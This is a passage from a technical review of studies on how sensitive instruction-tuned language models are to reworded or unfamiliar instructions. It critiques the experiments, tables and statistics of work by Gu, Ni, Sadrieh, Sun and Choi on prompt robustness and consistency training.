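Only some of these changes reword the instruction without changing the task. Reordering the sentences usually keeps the task the same, and it lowered performance by less than a point when the model had only the definition. Replacing words often fails to preserve the task. A smaller language model chose the replacements, and in the paper's own example it turned "an incorrect English sentence" into "an incorrect English language". Deleting words at random can remove a "not" or the name of a permitted answer. The losses of 6 to 15 points in the middle rows therefore reflect both unfamiliar phrasing and missing information.

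Gu and colleagues conclude that worked examples matter more than the definition, and that a random definition with examples mostly beats the correct definition without them. "Mostly" is generous, since the random definition with examples won in only 7 of the 12 English categories, and the correct definition alone won by nearly 12 points on textual entailment.

The graduate students' rewritten instructions are better evidence about wording, because two checkers confirmed that each was valid for its task and different enough from the original. Averaged over the twelve categories, the smaller model scored 0.6 points lower with the rewritten instructions than with the originals, and the 11-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 points lower. Gu and colleagues call the models "considerably robust" to paraphrase.

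However, they ran this test only with worked examples in the prompt. Examples can make the definition unnecessary, in which case paraphrasing it would do little harm. Even with examples, substituting another task's definition lowered the smaller model's score most on dialogue acts and textual entailment. The students' versions also moved the score most in these two categories, down by 5.4 points and up by 7.9. One would expect this pattern if the models were sensitive to the definition's wording mainly where they used the definition, but twelve categories with at most two rewritten tasks each can't establish a rule.

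The test with short prompts and no worked examples used DiversePrompt, a collection of 24 tasks with about eight prompts per task, averaging 11 words each. Scores were low on most tasks and often varied considerably between prompts. Gu and colleagues infer that paraphrased prompts cannot guarantee consistent performance without examples. But the instructions were shorter than the students' definitions, there were no examples, and the tasks were different. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that either the prompt format or the unfamiliar tasks could explain the low scores.

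Comparing prompts within one task avoids this problem, provided that they state the same task. The prompts for changing active sentences to passive plainly do, and the larger model scored between 88.2 and 97.8 on them, measured by word overlap with the reference answer. Its scores on the negation prompts varied more, from 63.3 to 82.8, but the three lowest-scoring prompts ask for an opposite meaning or fact, while the others ask for a negation. The negation of "the glass is full" is "the glass is not full", but its opposite might well be "the glass is empty", which overlaps less with the reference. Some of the variation in negation scores is probably due to the prompts asking for slightly different things.

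With a few possible exceptions, all these results concern sensitivity to wording on tasks the model has not practised. A model without examples or practice has to get the task from the instruction, so damaging the instruction should lower its accuracy more than that of a model that can recognise a familiar task from the input. The size of the losses therefore can't be applied to seen tasks. The possible exceptions are tasks such as sentiment classification, which Gu and colleagues say occur in both collections. If the model had trained on them, the short prompts were new wordings of seen tasks. The smaller model averaged only 34.1 per cent correct on sentiment across the prompts, with a spread of 8.9, but there is no score for it on the same items under an instruction from the tuning data to compare this with.

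### One set of sentences, two formats

Ni and colleagues noticed a different flaw in earlier comparisons of seen and unseen instructions, which had changed the items along with the instructions. To fix this, they kept the sentences the same and presented each one in two ways.

One test sentence describes Richard Gage as a long-standing member of the American Institute of Architects. In the relation extraction format, the model must classify the relationship between two named entities using codes such as "per:employee_of", "per:schools_attended" and "no_relation". In the question-answering format, it must choose which statement it can infer from the sentence, for example that Gage is an employee of the institute or that he studied there. The researchers took this conversion from earlier work, wrote three further wordings for each format, and tested six models on 1,000 items from each of four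 datasets. They classify question answering as a seen task and relation extraction as an unseen one.

These results are for Flan-T5-11B, a T5 model tuned on a large collection of language tasks. The scores are F1, which combines the share of the model's predicted relations that are correct with the share of the correct relations that it predicts. The spread is across the four wordings.

| Dataset | Question answering | Spread | Relation extraction | Spread | Drop in score |
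|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 53.2 | 1.3 | 49.1 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| RETACRED | 66.8 | 1.3 | 49.8 | 3.8 | 17.0 |
| TACREV | 51.5 | 0.6 | 51.3 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| SemEval | 35.0 | 0.1 | 16.1 | 3.0 | 18.9 |

Ni and colleagues attribute the lower scores on relation extraction to unseen instructions. They write that all models did worse in that format, which is true of each model's average over the four datasets. But in 6 of the 24 comparisons on individual datasets, the model scored higher on relation extraction than on question answering. On TACRED, for example, Flan-T5-3B scored 55.7 on relation extraction and 51.6 on question answering.

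The larger difficulty is that the two formats differ in more than wording. The sentence and, more or less, the underlying decision are the same, but the permitted answers have changed from statements in plain English to database codes. A model might interpret both instructions correctly and still be better at judging whether "Gage is an employee of the institute" follows from a sentence than at working out what "per:employee_of" covers. The uneven drops fit this explanation. The instruction texts were the same for every dataset, yet Flan-T5-11B lost 17.0 points on RETACRED and 0.2 on TACREV, both revisions of TACRED. The change of instruction can't by itself explain this difference, so its effect must at least depend on the sentences, labels or answer options that go with it.

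Even if one ignores the answer options and accepts that question answering was seen and relation extraction unseen, the comparison doesn't give the effect of wording. Nothing suggests that the question-answering instructions came from the models' tuning data, since they were written for these datasets or added by Ni and colleagues. If all eight wordings were new, the question-answering format belongs to the "only wording new" condition and the relation-extraction format to "both new". Subtracting one result from the other then cancels the wording effect, which the study set out to measure, and leaves the task effect plus the interaction.

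The labels "seen" and "unseen" are doubtful for some of the models. Ni and colleagues state that all six were tuned on question answering but not on relation extraction, but they don't report searching the tuning data. They later say that Alpaca and Vicuna had little or no training on standard language-processing tasks, which is hard to reconcile with calling question answering seen. Vicuna was tuned on conversations shared by users, which could include almost any task.

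The spread within each format comes much closer to measuring the effect of wording, because the sentences, answer options and task stay fixed. TACREV is the most useful dataset here because Flan-T5-11B scored almost the same in both formats, but its spread was 0.6 in one and 3.0 in the other. A difference in ability can't explain that gap, which suggests that the model's answers depended more on wording in the less familiar format. However, this is a single result from four wordings per format, and the 3-billion-parameter version had almost equal spreads on the same dataset (2.3 and 2.6).

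Ni and colleagues extend the comparison to five sizes of Flan-T5 and find a larger spread for relation extraction than for question answering in 17 of 20 cases. Six of the 20 should probably be set aside. The three smallest models have the same question-answering spread on TACRED (1.21) and the same spread on TACREV (1.63). Models of different sizes are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places on two datasets, so a copying error seems more likely. Relation extraction still has the larger spread in 11 of the remaining 14 cases, though in one of the other three the difference is only 0.01.

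The experiment does support turning the relation codes into statements for relation extraction, since this usually helped these models. To find out why it helped, one could test each type of instruction with both the codes and the statements as options.

### A comparison of training methods

Sadrieh's thesis is the most recent of these studies and describes its data most carefully. Sadrieh tuned four base models on 48 datasets. None of the models had earlier instruction tuning, which rules out that source of unknown wordings but not pretraining. Every template had to keep the dataset's type of task. One rejected template turned sentence completion into topic classification, which would have put a training task in the test.

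The validation split uses the tuning tasks and templates with new items, while the test split has 11 datasets with new tasks and new templates. The tasks are new by T0's standard, which is looser than FLAN's. The tuning data include three sets of paraphrase judgements and the test split includes natural language inference, a combination that Wei and colleagues avoided.

On these splits, Sadrieh compared several ways of making a model robust to wording. The simplest, which shuffles the examples under all their templates into one training set, had the highest average test score for three of the four models. This is a sound comparison of the methods on unseen tasks with unseen wordings, because they were all evaluated on the same test. The explanations of why the methods differ are less well supported.

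**Template coverage.** Sadrieh also tuned each model in three separate runs, each using only the first, second or third template for every dataset. The shuffled run's lead over their average was much larger on the validation split. The figures below are differences in Rouge-L points, on a 0-to-100 scale that measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference.

| Model | Lead on seen tasks | Lead on unseen tasks |
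|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 12.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.3 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1 | 6.3 |

Sadrieh explains that the shuffled run had trained on all the validation templates, while each single-template run had trained on only one. Every template in the test split was new to every run, so the lead shrank. Sadrieh takes this to confirm that the advantage "largely stems from template coverage".

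This explanation is reasonable, but the tasks also changed between the splits. The shuffled run presents each training example once per template, about five times on average, so it takes several times as many training steps. If the extra steps made the model better at the tuning tasks in general, that too would make its lead larger on those tasks than on unfamiliar ones. Sadrieh reports that longer training brought no gains in early tests, which counts against this possibility, but gives no figures.

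The raw scores allow a partial check. On the validation split, the Llama3.2-1B run tuned on first templates scored 65.3 with the best template for each dataset, so it scored at most 65.3 with the templates it was tuned on. The shuffled run scored 66.2 even with the worst template for each dataset. It therefore beat the single-template run on the templates that run was tuned on, where wider template coverage was no advantage. If the shuffled run scored about as well on those templates as it did on average (70.5), at least 5 points of its 12-point lead came from something other than wider coverage. For the other three models, the two runs' score ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive.

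More templates also helped a little on unseen tasks, even though none of the runs had trained on any of the test templates. As Sadrieh increased the number of templates per dataset from one to two, three and finally about five, Qwen3-0.6B's average on these tasks rose from 52.1 to 53.2, 53.8 and 54.8. Llama3.2-1B's scores were more erratic (48.1, 52.7, 49.1 and 52.2). The experiment increased the variety of wording and the number of training steps together, so either could have produced the gains.

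**Failed transfer.** The other explanation is that the penalty for inconsistent output probabilities improves consistency on seen tasks, but the improvement does not transfer to unseen ones. The fairest comparison is with a run that arranged its training batches the same way but used no penalty. For both Llama models, the penalty brought the output distributions for different templates closer together on the validation split (seen tasks) and moved them slightly further apart on the test split (unseen tasks). With Llama3.1-8B, for example, the average divergence between templates (zero if the distributions are identical) fell from 0.025 to 0.021 on seen tasks but rose from 0.058 to 0.062 on unseen ones.

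Sadrieh calls this a failure of "cross-task transfer" in one place and a failure on unseen formulations and tasks in another. Only the second description fits the evidence, because the tasks and templates changed together.

Failed transfer also doesn't explain the method's performance well. Llama3.1-8B lost its advantage in consistency on the test split, but its average score there was 65.5 with the penalty and 64.0 without it, and its score with the worst templates rose from 50.8 to 56.3. Qwen3-0.6B scored 3.6 points lower with the penalty than without it on the test split, but it was already 3.9 points behind on the validation split, where both the tasks and the templates were familiar and nothing had to transfer. Poor tuning is at least as plausible an explanation, since Sadrieh chose the strength of the penalty on Llama3.2-1B alone and used it for all four models.

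Both explanations depend on the missing condition, seen tasks with unseen templates. The single-template runs come close to it, because their validation scores cover one template used in training and several that were not. But the thesis reports only the average, best and worst template scores for each run. Separate scores for the trained template and the others would show the gap between seen and unseen templates. For the shuffled runs and the consistency penalty, Sadrieh would have to leave one template per dataset out of tuning and use it on the validation items.

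## Seen and unseen instructions on the same benchmark questions

None of the six studies in the previous section reports separate scores for familiar and new instructions on the same items. Sun and colleagues made that comparison in 2023 and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their models date from 2021 to 2023 and have at most 20 billion parameters, so the scores describe an earlier generation of models. The design is still worth examining closely because it holds the questions fixed but lets several things besides the wording vary.

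### The two sets of instructions

From the tuning data of three model families, Flan-T5, Alpaca and T0++ (a version of T0 tuned on more datasets), the researchers picked out instructions general enough to fit any task of one type. For multiple-choice question answering, they picked 50 from Flan-T5's data, 20 from Alpaca's and 13 from T0++'s. The counts, in the same order, were 18, 11 and 7 for two-way classification, and 35, 20 and 8 for classification into several categories.

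The new instructions came from 36 graduate students in language processing, who were recruited and asked to write whatever they thought would work best with instruction-tuned models. The evaluation used 20 of these instructions for MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and ten for each of 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a selection from a larger collaborative benchmark. Each model answered the same questions, by forced choice, with both the seen and the new instructions, so harder questions can't explain a lower score.

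The table shows how many points each model lost when the new instructions replaced the seen ones. A minus sign marks a gain, and the last column averages the other four.

| Model | MMLU | BIG-bench question answering | Two-way classification | Multi-class classification | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 0.6 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
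| T0++ (11B) | −0.2 | −0.7 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca-13B | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 5.2 |

The paper's text gives larger figures than its table. The introduction reports a drop of 6.9 points for Flan-T5-11B, but the table gives 2.2, and that model lost no more than 3.4 on any task type. A later passage says the average loss across models was "over five points", but the five averages in the table have a mean of 3.8, and only the Alpaca models lost more than five. The version submitted to ICLR repeats both claims, though its chart shows the smaller numbers. The table's figures are the ones to cite because they agree closely with the task-by-task results in the appendix.

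### Where the losses come from

Sun and colleagues state in their abstract that new instructions "consistently" degrade performance. They also publish the average for every model on every BIG-bench Lite task, giving 70 comparisons. Models scored lower with the new instructions in 45 of these, higher in 24 and the same in one. The tendency is clear but has many exceptions, and a handful of tasks account for most of the large losses.

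Alpaca's 15.7-point loss on multi-class classification is an average over two tasks. On language identification, Alpaca-7B did slightly better with the new instructions (14.7 against 12.9). On VitaminC, which asks whether evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither, it fell from 51.4 to 18.1, and Alpaca-13B fell from 54.9 to 23.6. Without VitaminC, the average loss would be about 1.3 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger. If the three answers were equally common, guessing would score about 33, well above the smaller model's 18. That model was probably favouring an answer that was rarely correct, so the new instructions may have affected how it chose among the labels more than its understanding of the task.

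Most of T0++'s loss comes from Winowhy, a task of judging whether a stated reason explains what a pronoun refers to. T0++ scored 99.6 on it with seen instructions and 60.9 with new ones, while no other model scored above 76.5 with either set. Because T0++ is otherwise unexceptional, its nearly perfect score suggests that its tuning data contained something very close to the test, or that the seen instructions revealed the answer. Without Winowhy, T0++ would have lost about half a point on average.

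The results depend so much on single tasks that the statistical tests deserve some caution. The submitted version marks the average loss as significant for every model except T0++, using a paired t-test over datasets. The same test on the 15 published averages, with MMLU counted once, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for Flan-T5-3B and about 0.11 for Flan-T5-11B and both Alpacas. The paper may have counted MMLU's 57 subjects separately, which would give most of the weight to the benchmark with the smallest and steadiest differences.

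A few instructions may also cause most of the drop in score within a single task. On BIG-bench's code description task, where the model picks the right description of a short program, Flan-T5-11B averaged 83.6 with seen instructions and 72.9 with new ones. The spread was 1.7 for the seen instructions and 22.2 for the new ones. If eight of the ten new instructions had scored about 84 and the other two about 30, which is close to guessing among four options, the mean and spread would almost match the published figures. A user would then have a small chance of choosing a very bad prompt, and the 10.7-point average loss would describe that risk poorly.

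The spreads differ partly because of how the researchers chose the seen instructions. The first three question-answering instructions in the Flan list all come from one training task. They share a long definition, with instructions to use commonsense knowledge and avoid mere associations, and differ mainly in the text around it. Scores will vary less across near-copies than across instructions that ten people wrote independently.

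### Specificity and answer format

The seen instructions are general, whereas most of the students' instructions describe one task, so a drop in performance could come from either the new wording or the added detail. Detail could hurt even though extra information should normally help, because these models were trained on general instructions across many datasets, and a longer or more detailed text might confuse a small model even when each sentence is useful.

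MMLU comes closest to a fair comparison because its seen and unseen instructions were both general. The researchers treated its 57 subjects as one task and asked the students for general question-answering instructions. Four of the five models lost less than a point or gained slightly on the unseen instructions, and Alpaca-7B lost 2.2 points. This is consistent with the idea that much of the loss elsewhere comes from the specificity of the instructions, but there are two other possible explanations. General instructions for multiple-choice questions tend to resemble each other, so the unseen ones may have differed little from the seen ones. A question followed by options A to D also makes the task so plain that the instruction may matter little.

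The form given to the students let them ask for either the letter of an option or its full text, and leave out any part of the item they considered a distraction. The new instructions could therefore also differ from the seen ones in answer format, and one that drops part of the item may no longer state the same task. The published procedure includes no second reader to check for this, whereas Gu and colleagues had two people approve each rewritten instruction. Some of the loss may come from instructions that were harder to answer correctly. A researcher could estimate how much by rescoring only the instructions that keep the full item and the original answer format.

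### Seen or unseen tasks

Because general instructions also work on new tasks, the comparison measures different things depending on whether the tuning data included the MMLU and BIG-bench tasks. If it didn't, only the task is new with the seen instructions, while both the task and the wording are new with the students' instructions. By the formula for the four conditions, the difference between the two scores is then the wording effect plus the interaction. If the tuning data did include the tasks, the difference is the wording effect alone.

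The study doesn't settle which applies. Most of the datasets are new to the models, but the types of task are familiar, and so are some of the tasks themselves. For instance, Flan-T5's tuning data include an instruction to identify which of eleven languages a news commentary is written in. BIG-bench's language identification task is therefore a new dataset for a task the model had been trained on, and Flan-T5-11B's score on it still fell from 38.9 to 31.6 with the new instructions.

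The submitted version adds three summarisation datasets: CNN/DM and XSum, which were part of tuning and so test seen tasks more directly, and MediaSum, which was not. The scores are ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap in pairs of consecutive words between the model's summary and a reference summary.

| Model | CNN/DM, seen | CNN/DM, new | XSum, seen | XSum, new | MediaSum, seen | MediaSum, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
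| Flan-T5-3B | 41.5 | 32.3 | 36.1 | 35.7 | 23.4 | 18.0 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 33.6 | 32.0 | 39.9 | 39.7 | 22.2 | 18.0 |
| T0 (11B) | 35.1 | 35.0 | 40.2 | 40.1 | 18.9 | 16.5 |

On CNN/DM and XSum, the losses range from 0.1 to about 9 points, so new wording can, but doesn't always, hurt performance on a task the model was trained on. The largest loss, for Flan-T5-3B on CNN/DM, is hard to interpret because the model scored 95.3 under both sets of instructions on BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning. The seen instructions may have led the model to imitate the style of the reference summaries, while the new ones led to equally good summaries in other words. BERTScore may also be too insensitive to show a difference in quality, as nearly every model in the experiment scored between 92 and 96. The sample is also unusual, because the experiment used only prompts under 512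 tokens, which left 17.6 per cent of the CNN/DM test set and 4 per cent of MediaSum.

Subtracting these results from the benchmark results wouldn't give the interaction, because the tasks and units differ. Later experiments more systematically apply seen and unseen wordings to tasks from the tuning data.

### Larger models and worked examples

To find out whether larger models cope better, Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with five sizes of Flan-T5. Averaged over the four task types, the task-level results give these losses:

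| Size of Flan-T5 | Points lost with new instructions |
|---|---|
| 80 million | −1.2 |
| 250 million | 0.5 |
| 780 million | 6.2 |
| 3 billion | 3.1 |
| 11 billion | 2.2 |

The smallest model looks the most robust only because its scores were already near chance and had little room to fall. It scored 29 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gets 25, and about 50 per cent on the two-way decisions with seen instructions. The gap is largest at 780 million parameters, again mainly because of VitaminC, where the score halved from 72.6 to 36.4. The paper concludes that the gap does not shrink with size, at least up to 11 billion parameters. That is a fair reading, although a moderate trend could go unnoticed among five models when the smallest is near chance and a mid-sized one is an outlier.

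The submitted version adds Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, which lost about 1.5 points on average. It also fits a line to all the datasets and suggests that robustness may improve slightly with size (p = 0.087). But as the paper describes the calculation, the positive slope would mean that the gap grows with size. Model size explains only 0.2 per cent of the variation, so the direction hardly matters. Better pretraining made no consistent difference either. After both were tuned on the Alpaca data, Llama 2 scored higher overall than its predecessor, Llama, but its gap was smaller on some types of task and larger on others.

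Gu and colleagues had found that worked examples in the prompt make a model less sensitive to changes in the instruction. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding one example to Flan-T5's prompts. On MMLU, the gap between seen and unseen instructions closed for both the 3- and 11-billion-parameter models, but it had been only about half a point. On the 13 BIG-bench tasks with scores in both conditions, the average gap rose slightly, from 3.7 to 4.0 points for the smaller model and from 2.7 to 3.1 for the larger. On language identification, the larger model scored 7.3 points lower with unseen instructions when given no example and 10.3 points lower when given one. The BIG-bench results therefore do not support the description of the gap in the paper's appendix as "significantly narrowed".

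Alpaca-7B gained more on MMLU. Its gap fell from 2.2 points to 1.1 with one example and 1.4 with three, while its spread grew from 1.4 to 3.9. The scores also depended on which examples the researchers drew, so adding examples partly replaced variation from instruction wording with variation from the choice of examples.

### Distance from the seen instructions

Sun and colleagues suspected that some new instructions worked less well than others because the model represented them as further from anything in its tuning data. For each prompt, they took the representation from the model's next-to-last layer as it produced the first token of its answer. They then measured the distance from each new instruction to the nearest seen one.

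For Flan-T5-11B, the average distance was 19.8 on MMLU, 25.3 on two-way classification, 26.1 on multi-class classification and 37.9 on BIG-bench question answering. The losses increased in the same order, from 0.5 to 2.0, 2.8 and 3.4 points. The relationship was weaker across individual instructions, where each additional unit of distance was associated with a further loss of about 0.2 per cent, which was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08).

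For Flan-T5-3B, the distance between seen and unseen instructions leaves much of the difference in performance loss unexplained. The unseen instructions were almost equally far from the seen ones on MMLU and on BIG-bench question answering (22.2 and 22.4), but the model's performance fell five times as much on the BIG-bench questions.

The researchers also measured the distance at the next-to-last layer, which is a problem because the model has nearly settled on the first token of its answer by then. Two instructions that lead it to different answers will tend to have different representations there, whatever caused the disagreement. An instruction that asks for the text of an option will also differ from one that asks for a letter. Some of the correlation between distance and loss may therefore just reflect differences in the model's answers. Measuring the distance at the end of the instruction,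 before the model has read the item, would better test whether unfamiliar wording causes the loss.

### Wrong but familiar instructions

Sun and colleagues claim that an instruction seen in tuning works better, even when it is for the wrong task, than a new instruction for the right one. They tested this on seven BIG-bench datasets, some of them outside the main comparison. When the task was to identify the language of a sentence, for example, the wrong instruction was to name the category that four words belong to. That instruction came from the tuning data and also required choosing an answer from a list. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for Flan-T5-11B and for a repeat of the test with the 3-billion-parameter model.

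| Instruction | Flan-T5-11B | Flan-T5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Seen, from the most similar training task | 60.5 | 58.1 |
| Seen, from a wrong task with the same answer format | 57.4 | 52.2 |
| New and correct, by students | 56.8 | 55.3 |
| New and correct, by the task's author | 56.4 | 44.2 |
| Seen and similar, with "not" inserted | 30.0 | 48.3 |
| Irrelevant nonsense | 39.3 | 30.6 |

For the larger model, the wrong instructions scored 0.6 points higher than the students' correct ones, which is effectively a tie. They scored higher on four datasets and lower on three, by up to 4 points in either direction, and the spread across instructions on a single dataset reached 6.3 points. For the smaller model, the students' instructions scored 3.1 points higher than the wrong ones, so the main result did not hold, although the wrong instructions still scored 8 points higher than the task authors' instructions.

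The tie is surprising, since one would expect the right instruction to score much higher. But the experiment doesn't show that familiarity made up for the wrong content. A wrong instruction still tells the model to choose from the options, and the item often makes clear what kind of choice to make. Isolating familiarity would require wrong instructions that the model had never seen but that used the same answer format. If those also scored about 57, having seen the instruction would not matter. The nonsense instructions can't serve as this control, because they differ from the wrong ones in answer format and relevance as well as familiarity.

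The larger model still appears to have used its instructions. Inserting "not" into them halved its accuracy, to below its score with nonsense instructions, as one would expect if it often followed the negated instruction by choosing a wrong answer. The effect varied by dataset. Accuracy fell from 78.0 to 11.2 on noun combinations but only from 38.9 to 36.9 on language identification, and it rose slightly on a test of reasoning about beliefs. The smaller model lost only about 10 points on average, so it seems to have missed the negation more often. Other researchers have used wrong instructions to test whether a model uses its instructions at all.

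### Training for the same answer under different wordings

The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose leaves the model itself unchanged. They put ten trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of every input. The vectors occupy the same place as words but correspond to none, and training adjusts only them. It works as follows:

1. Draw about 1,000 examples from the model's tuning data and have GPT-4 paraphrase each instruction three times.
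2. Give the model the same item under the original instruction and under the paraphrases.
3. Penalise it for a wrong answer, and also for giving the possible answers different probabilities under a paraphrase than under the original.
4. Adjust the soft prompt to reduce the total penalty.

The second penalty in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the original instruction gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while a paraphrase gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is

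> 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 0.31

and it would be zero if the probabilities matched. For longer answers the program adds up the divergence at each word or piece of a word, then averages over the paraphrases. The full penalty is

> (1 − λ) × penalty for wrong answers + λ × average divergence

with λ set to 0.8, so agreement between wordings receives most of the weight. The first term is still necessary, because a model that gave every item the same answer would agree with itself perfectly.

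| Model and benchmark | Seen, before | Seen, after | New, before | New, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B, MMLU | 48.1 | 48.1 | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| Flan-T5-3B, BIG-bench Lite | 56.1 | 55.9 | 51.9 | 53.7 |
| Alpaca-7B, MMLU | 41.9 | 42.4 | 39.7 | 41.8 |
| Alpaca-7B, BIG-bench Lite | 47.6 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 46.6 |

On BIG-bench Lite, scores with the unseen instructions rose by 1.8 points for Flan-T5-3B and 3.7 for Alpaca-7B, while scores with the seen instructions barely changed. The gap between the two sets shrank from 4.2 to 2.2 points for Flan-T5-3B and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Alpaca-7B. A general improvement in ability would have raised both scores, so this pattern suggests that the models became better at handling wording. The improvement also carried over from paraphrases of training instructions to the students' instructions for benchmark tasks. Sadrieh later tested a similar penalty and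 found that the gain in consistency did not transfer to new tasks with new templates.

The improvement seems to come from the divergence term. A soft prompt trained on the same paraphrases without that term raised scores under the new instructions by no more than 0.3 points. Tuning all of the model's parameters on the paraphrases lowered scores, by about 9 points for Flan-T5-3B on BIG-bench Lite, probably because the model lost some of the effects of its earlier tuning. Sun and colleagues also retrained both models from the start with the paraphrases mixed into the original data, which narrowed the MMLU gap by only 0.1 points. They take this as evidence that alignment works better than simply adding instructions, but the paraphrases made up only a small part of the data, so the comparison provides little evidence about tuning with many wordings of every task.

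Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new instructions' representations moving closer to those of the seen ones. The Flan-T5-3B results on two-way classification fit this explanation, since the distance fell from 30.1 to 27.9 and accuracy rose by 4.2 per cent. But on question answering, accuracy rose by 0.4 per cent although the distance increased, and on multi-class classification, accuracy rose by only 0.3 per cent although the distance fell by 1.4. The evidence that the method helps is stronger than the evidence for this explanation, but the benefit also depends on the paraphrases. When Llama 2 wrote them instead of GPT-4, Flan-T5-3B scored 50.8 under the new BIG-bench instructions, about a point lower than without any remedy.

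## New wordings for tasks the model was tuned on

Sun and colleagues tested models that had already been tuned, so they could not be sure which benchmark tasks the tuning had included. Researchers who tune a model themselves know which tasks and instructions they used, so they can test it on the same tasks with new items and new instructions.

Choi (2026) used new wordings to test models on search tasks they had been tuned on. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with agents, which are models that choose a series of actions to reach a goal. Wei and colleagues (2025) used this kind of experiment to test PAFT, their method of varying the prompt during fine-tuning.

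| Experiment | Wordings in tuning | Wordings in the test | Test items | Score with a seen wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi | 1 per model | 10 new | new search queries | no |
| Aissi and colleagues, one prompt | 1 | the same 1 and 3 new | episodes of the training games | yes |
| Aissi and colleagues, four prompts | 4 | the same 4 and 1 new | episodes of the training games | yes |
| Wei and colleagues | 1, or 400 | 50, not all of them new | benchmark questions | no |

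### Search models tuned on one instruction

Choi tuned each model on 10,000 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages, using the same instruction for every pair. In half of the pairs, the passage had been judged relevant to the query. In the other half, it came from the top 1,000 results of BM25, a standard keyword search method, excluding those judged relevant. In the test, each model reordered the top 100 BM25 results for queries from a separate test set, once under each of the ten paraphrases.

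The scores are nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Scores for tuned models are averages over three training runs. "Short" and "long" refer to the two main training instructions, which ask whether the passage "answers the query" and whether it gives "a clear, dedicated answer", respectively.

| Model | Tuned on | Mean | Lowest | Highest | Spread |
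|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | not tuned for search | 0.374 | 0.200 | 0.475 | 0.0905 |
| | short instruction | 0.524 | 0.480 | 0.555 | 0.0265 |
| | long instruction | 0.501 | 0.455 | 0.547 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | not tuned for search | 0.638 | 0.568 | 0.691 | 0.0332 |
| | short instruction | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.741 | 0.0143 |
| | long instruction | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.728 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | not tuned for search | 0.710 | 0.689 | 0.727 | 0.0126 |
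| | short instruction | 0.740 | 0.727 | 0.751 | 0.0086 |
| | long instruction | 0.729 | 0.690 | 0.746 | 0.0189 |

Tuning on one instruction raised the two smaller models' scores with all ten others. After tuning on the short instruction, both models ranked passages better with their worst new wording than they had with their best one before tuning. The spread in scores across wordings fell by 54 to 71 per cent, and the 95 per cent intervals for all four reductions exclude zero.

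Some of this narrowing probably comes from the models ranking passages better after tuning. The 4B model tuned on the long instruction has the same mean as the untuned 8B model and a similar spread (0.0152 against 0.0126). But the untuned 4B model ranks passages considerably better than the tuned 1.7B model, so the 1.7B model should vary more if spread depends only on ability. Instead, it varies slightly less (0.0265 against 0.0332). Tuning therefore seems to have made the smallest model steadier than its ranking ability alone would predict, although Choi gives no interval for that comparison.

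The two instructions that gave the 1.7B model its lowest scores before tuning still gave the lowest scores after it was tuned on the short instruction, but the gap between them and the other instructions had shrunk.

### The 8B model

At 8B, the short instruction lowered the spread by 31 per cent and the long one raised it by 50 per cent. Neither change is reliable by itself, because both intervals include zero (−0.0151 to 0.0032 for the short instruction and −0.0073 to 0.0166 for the long one). The difference between the two changes is reliable, at 0.0103 with an interval from 0.0021 to 0.0173.

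This sounds contradictory but isn't. Choi calculated the intervals by drawing a new sample of the test queries 10,000 times and working out the spreads again each time. Each change is a spread after tuning minus the same spread before tuning, so the uncertainty in the "before" figure affects both. It cancels when one change is subtracted from the other:

> (long − before) − (short − before) = long − short

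The difference was positive in each of the three training runs (0.0116, 0.0064 and 0.0128). A third training instruction, of intermediate length, gave almost the same difference relative to the short one (0.0106), also positive in every run. Three runs are too few to say much about how training runs vary in general, as Choi acknowledges, but the result doesn't depend on any single run.

On average, the 8B model scored 0.011 lower after tuning on the long instruction than after tuning on the short one. Three of the ten test instructions account for about 70 per cent of this difference. Without those three, the spreads calculated from the published averages are nearly equal, at about 0.007 for the long instruction and 0.006 for the short one. Removing the largest differences is bound to shrink a contrast, but here it suggests that the long instruction left the model weak on a few particular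 wordings rather than on new wordings generally.

The model did worst with the barest wording, which begins "Does the passage answer the query?" It scored 0.702 with this wording before tuning and 0.690 after tuning on the long instruction. Scores also varied much more across the three runs than for any other wording, with a standard deviation of 0.020, while no other wording exceeded 0.010. The paper prints only one other test instruction, so it is hard to tell whether brevity was the problem.

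That other instruction is the one that shares a phrase with the short training instruction. If recognising the phrase had helped, models tuned on the short instruction should have an unusually large advantage with that instruction. Their advantage is only slightly above average at the smaller sizes, and at 8B it is 0.0025, well below the average of 0.011, so recognising the phrase can't explain the 8B result.

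The strictness of the training instruction might explain the larger spread. Both of the instructions that left the 8B model with a larger spread rule out passages that merely share the query's topic. The short instruction does not, and neither do the two printed test instructions. A model tuned on a strict definition was therefore tested, at least some of the time, on a looser one, while a model tuned on the short instruction was tested on the definition used in its tuning. However, Choi used the same pairs with the same labels whichever instruction accompanied them, so nothing in the tuning rewarded a stricter standard. Adding a training instruction as long as the long one, but with the short one's criterion, would help to separate the effect of length from that of strictness.

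### Other model families, and a missing comparison

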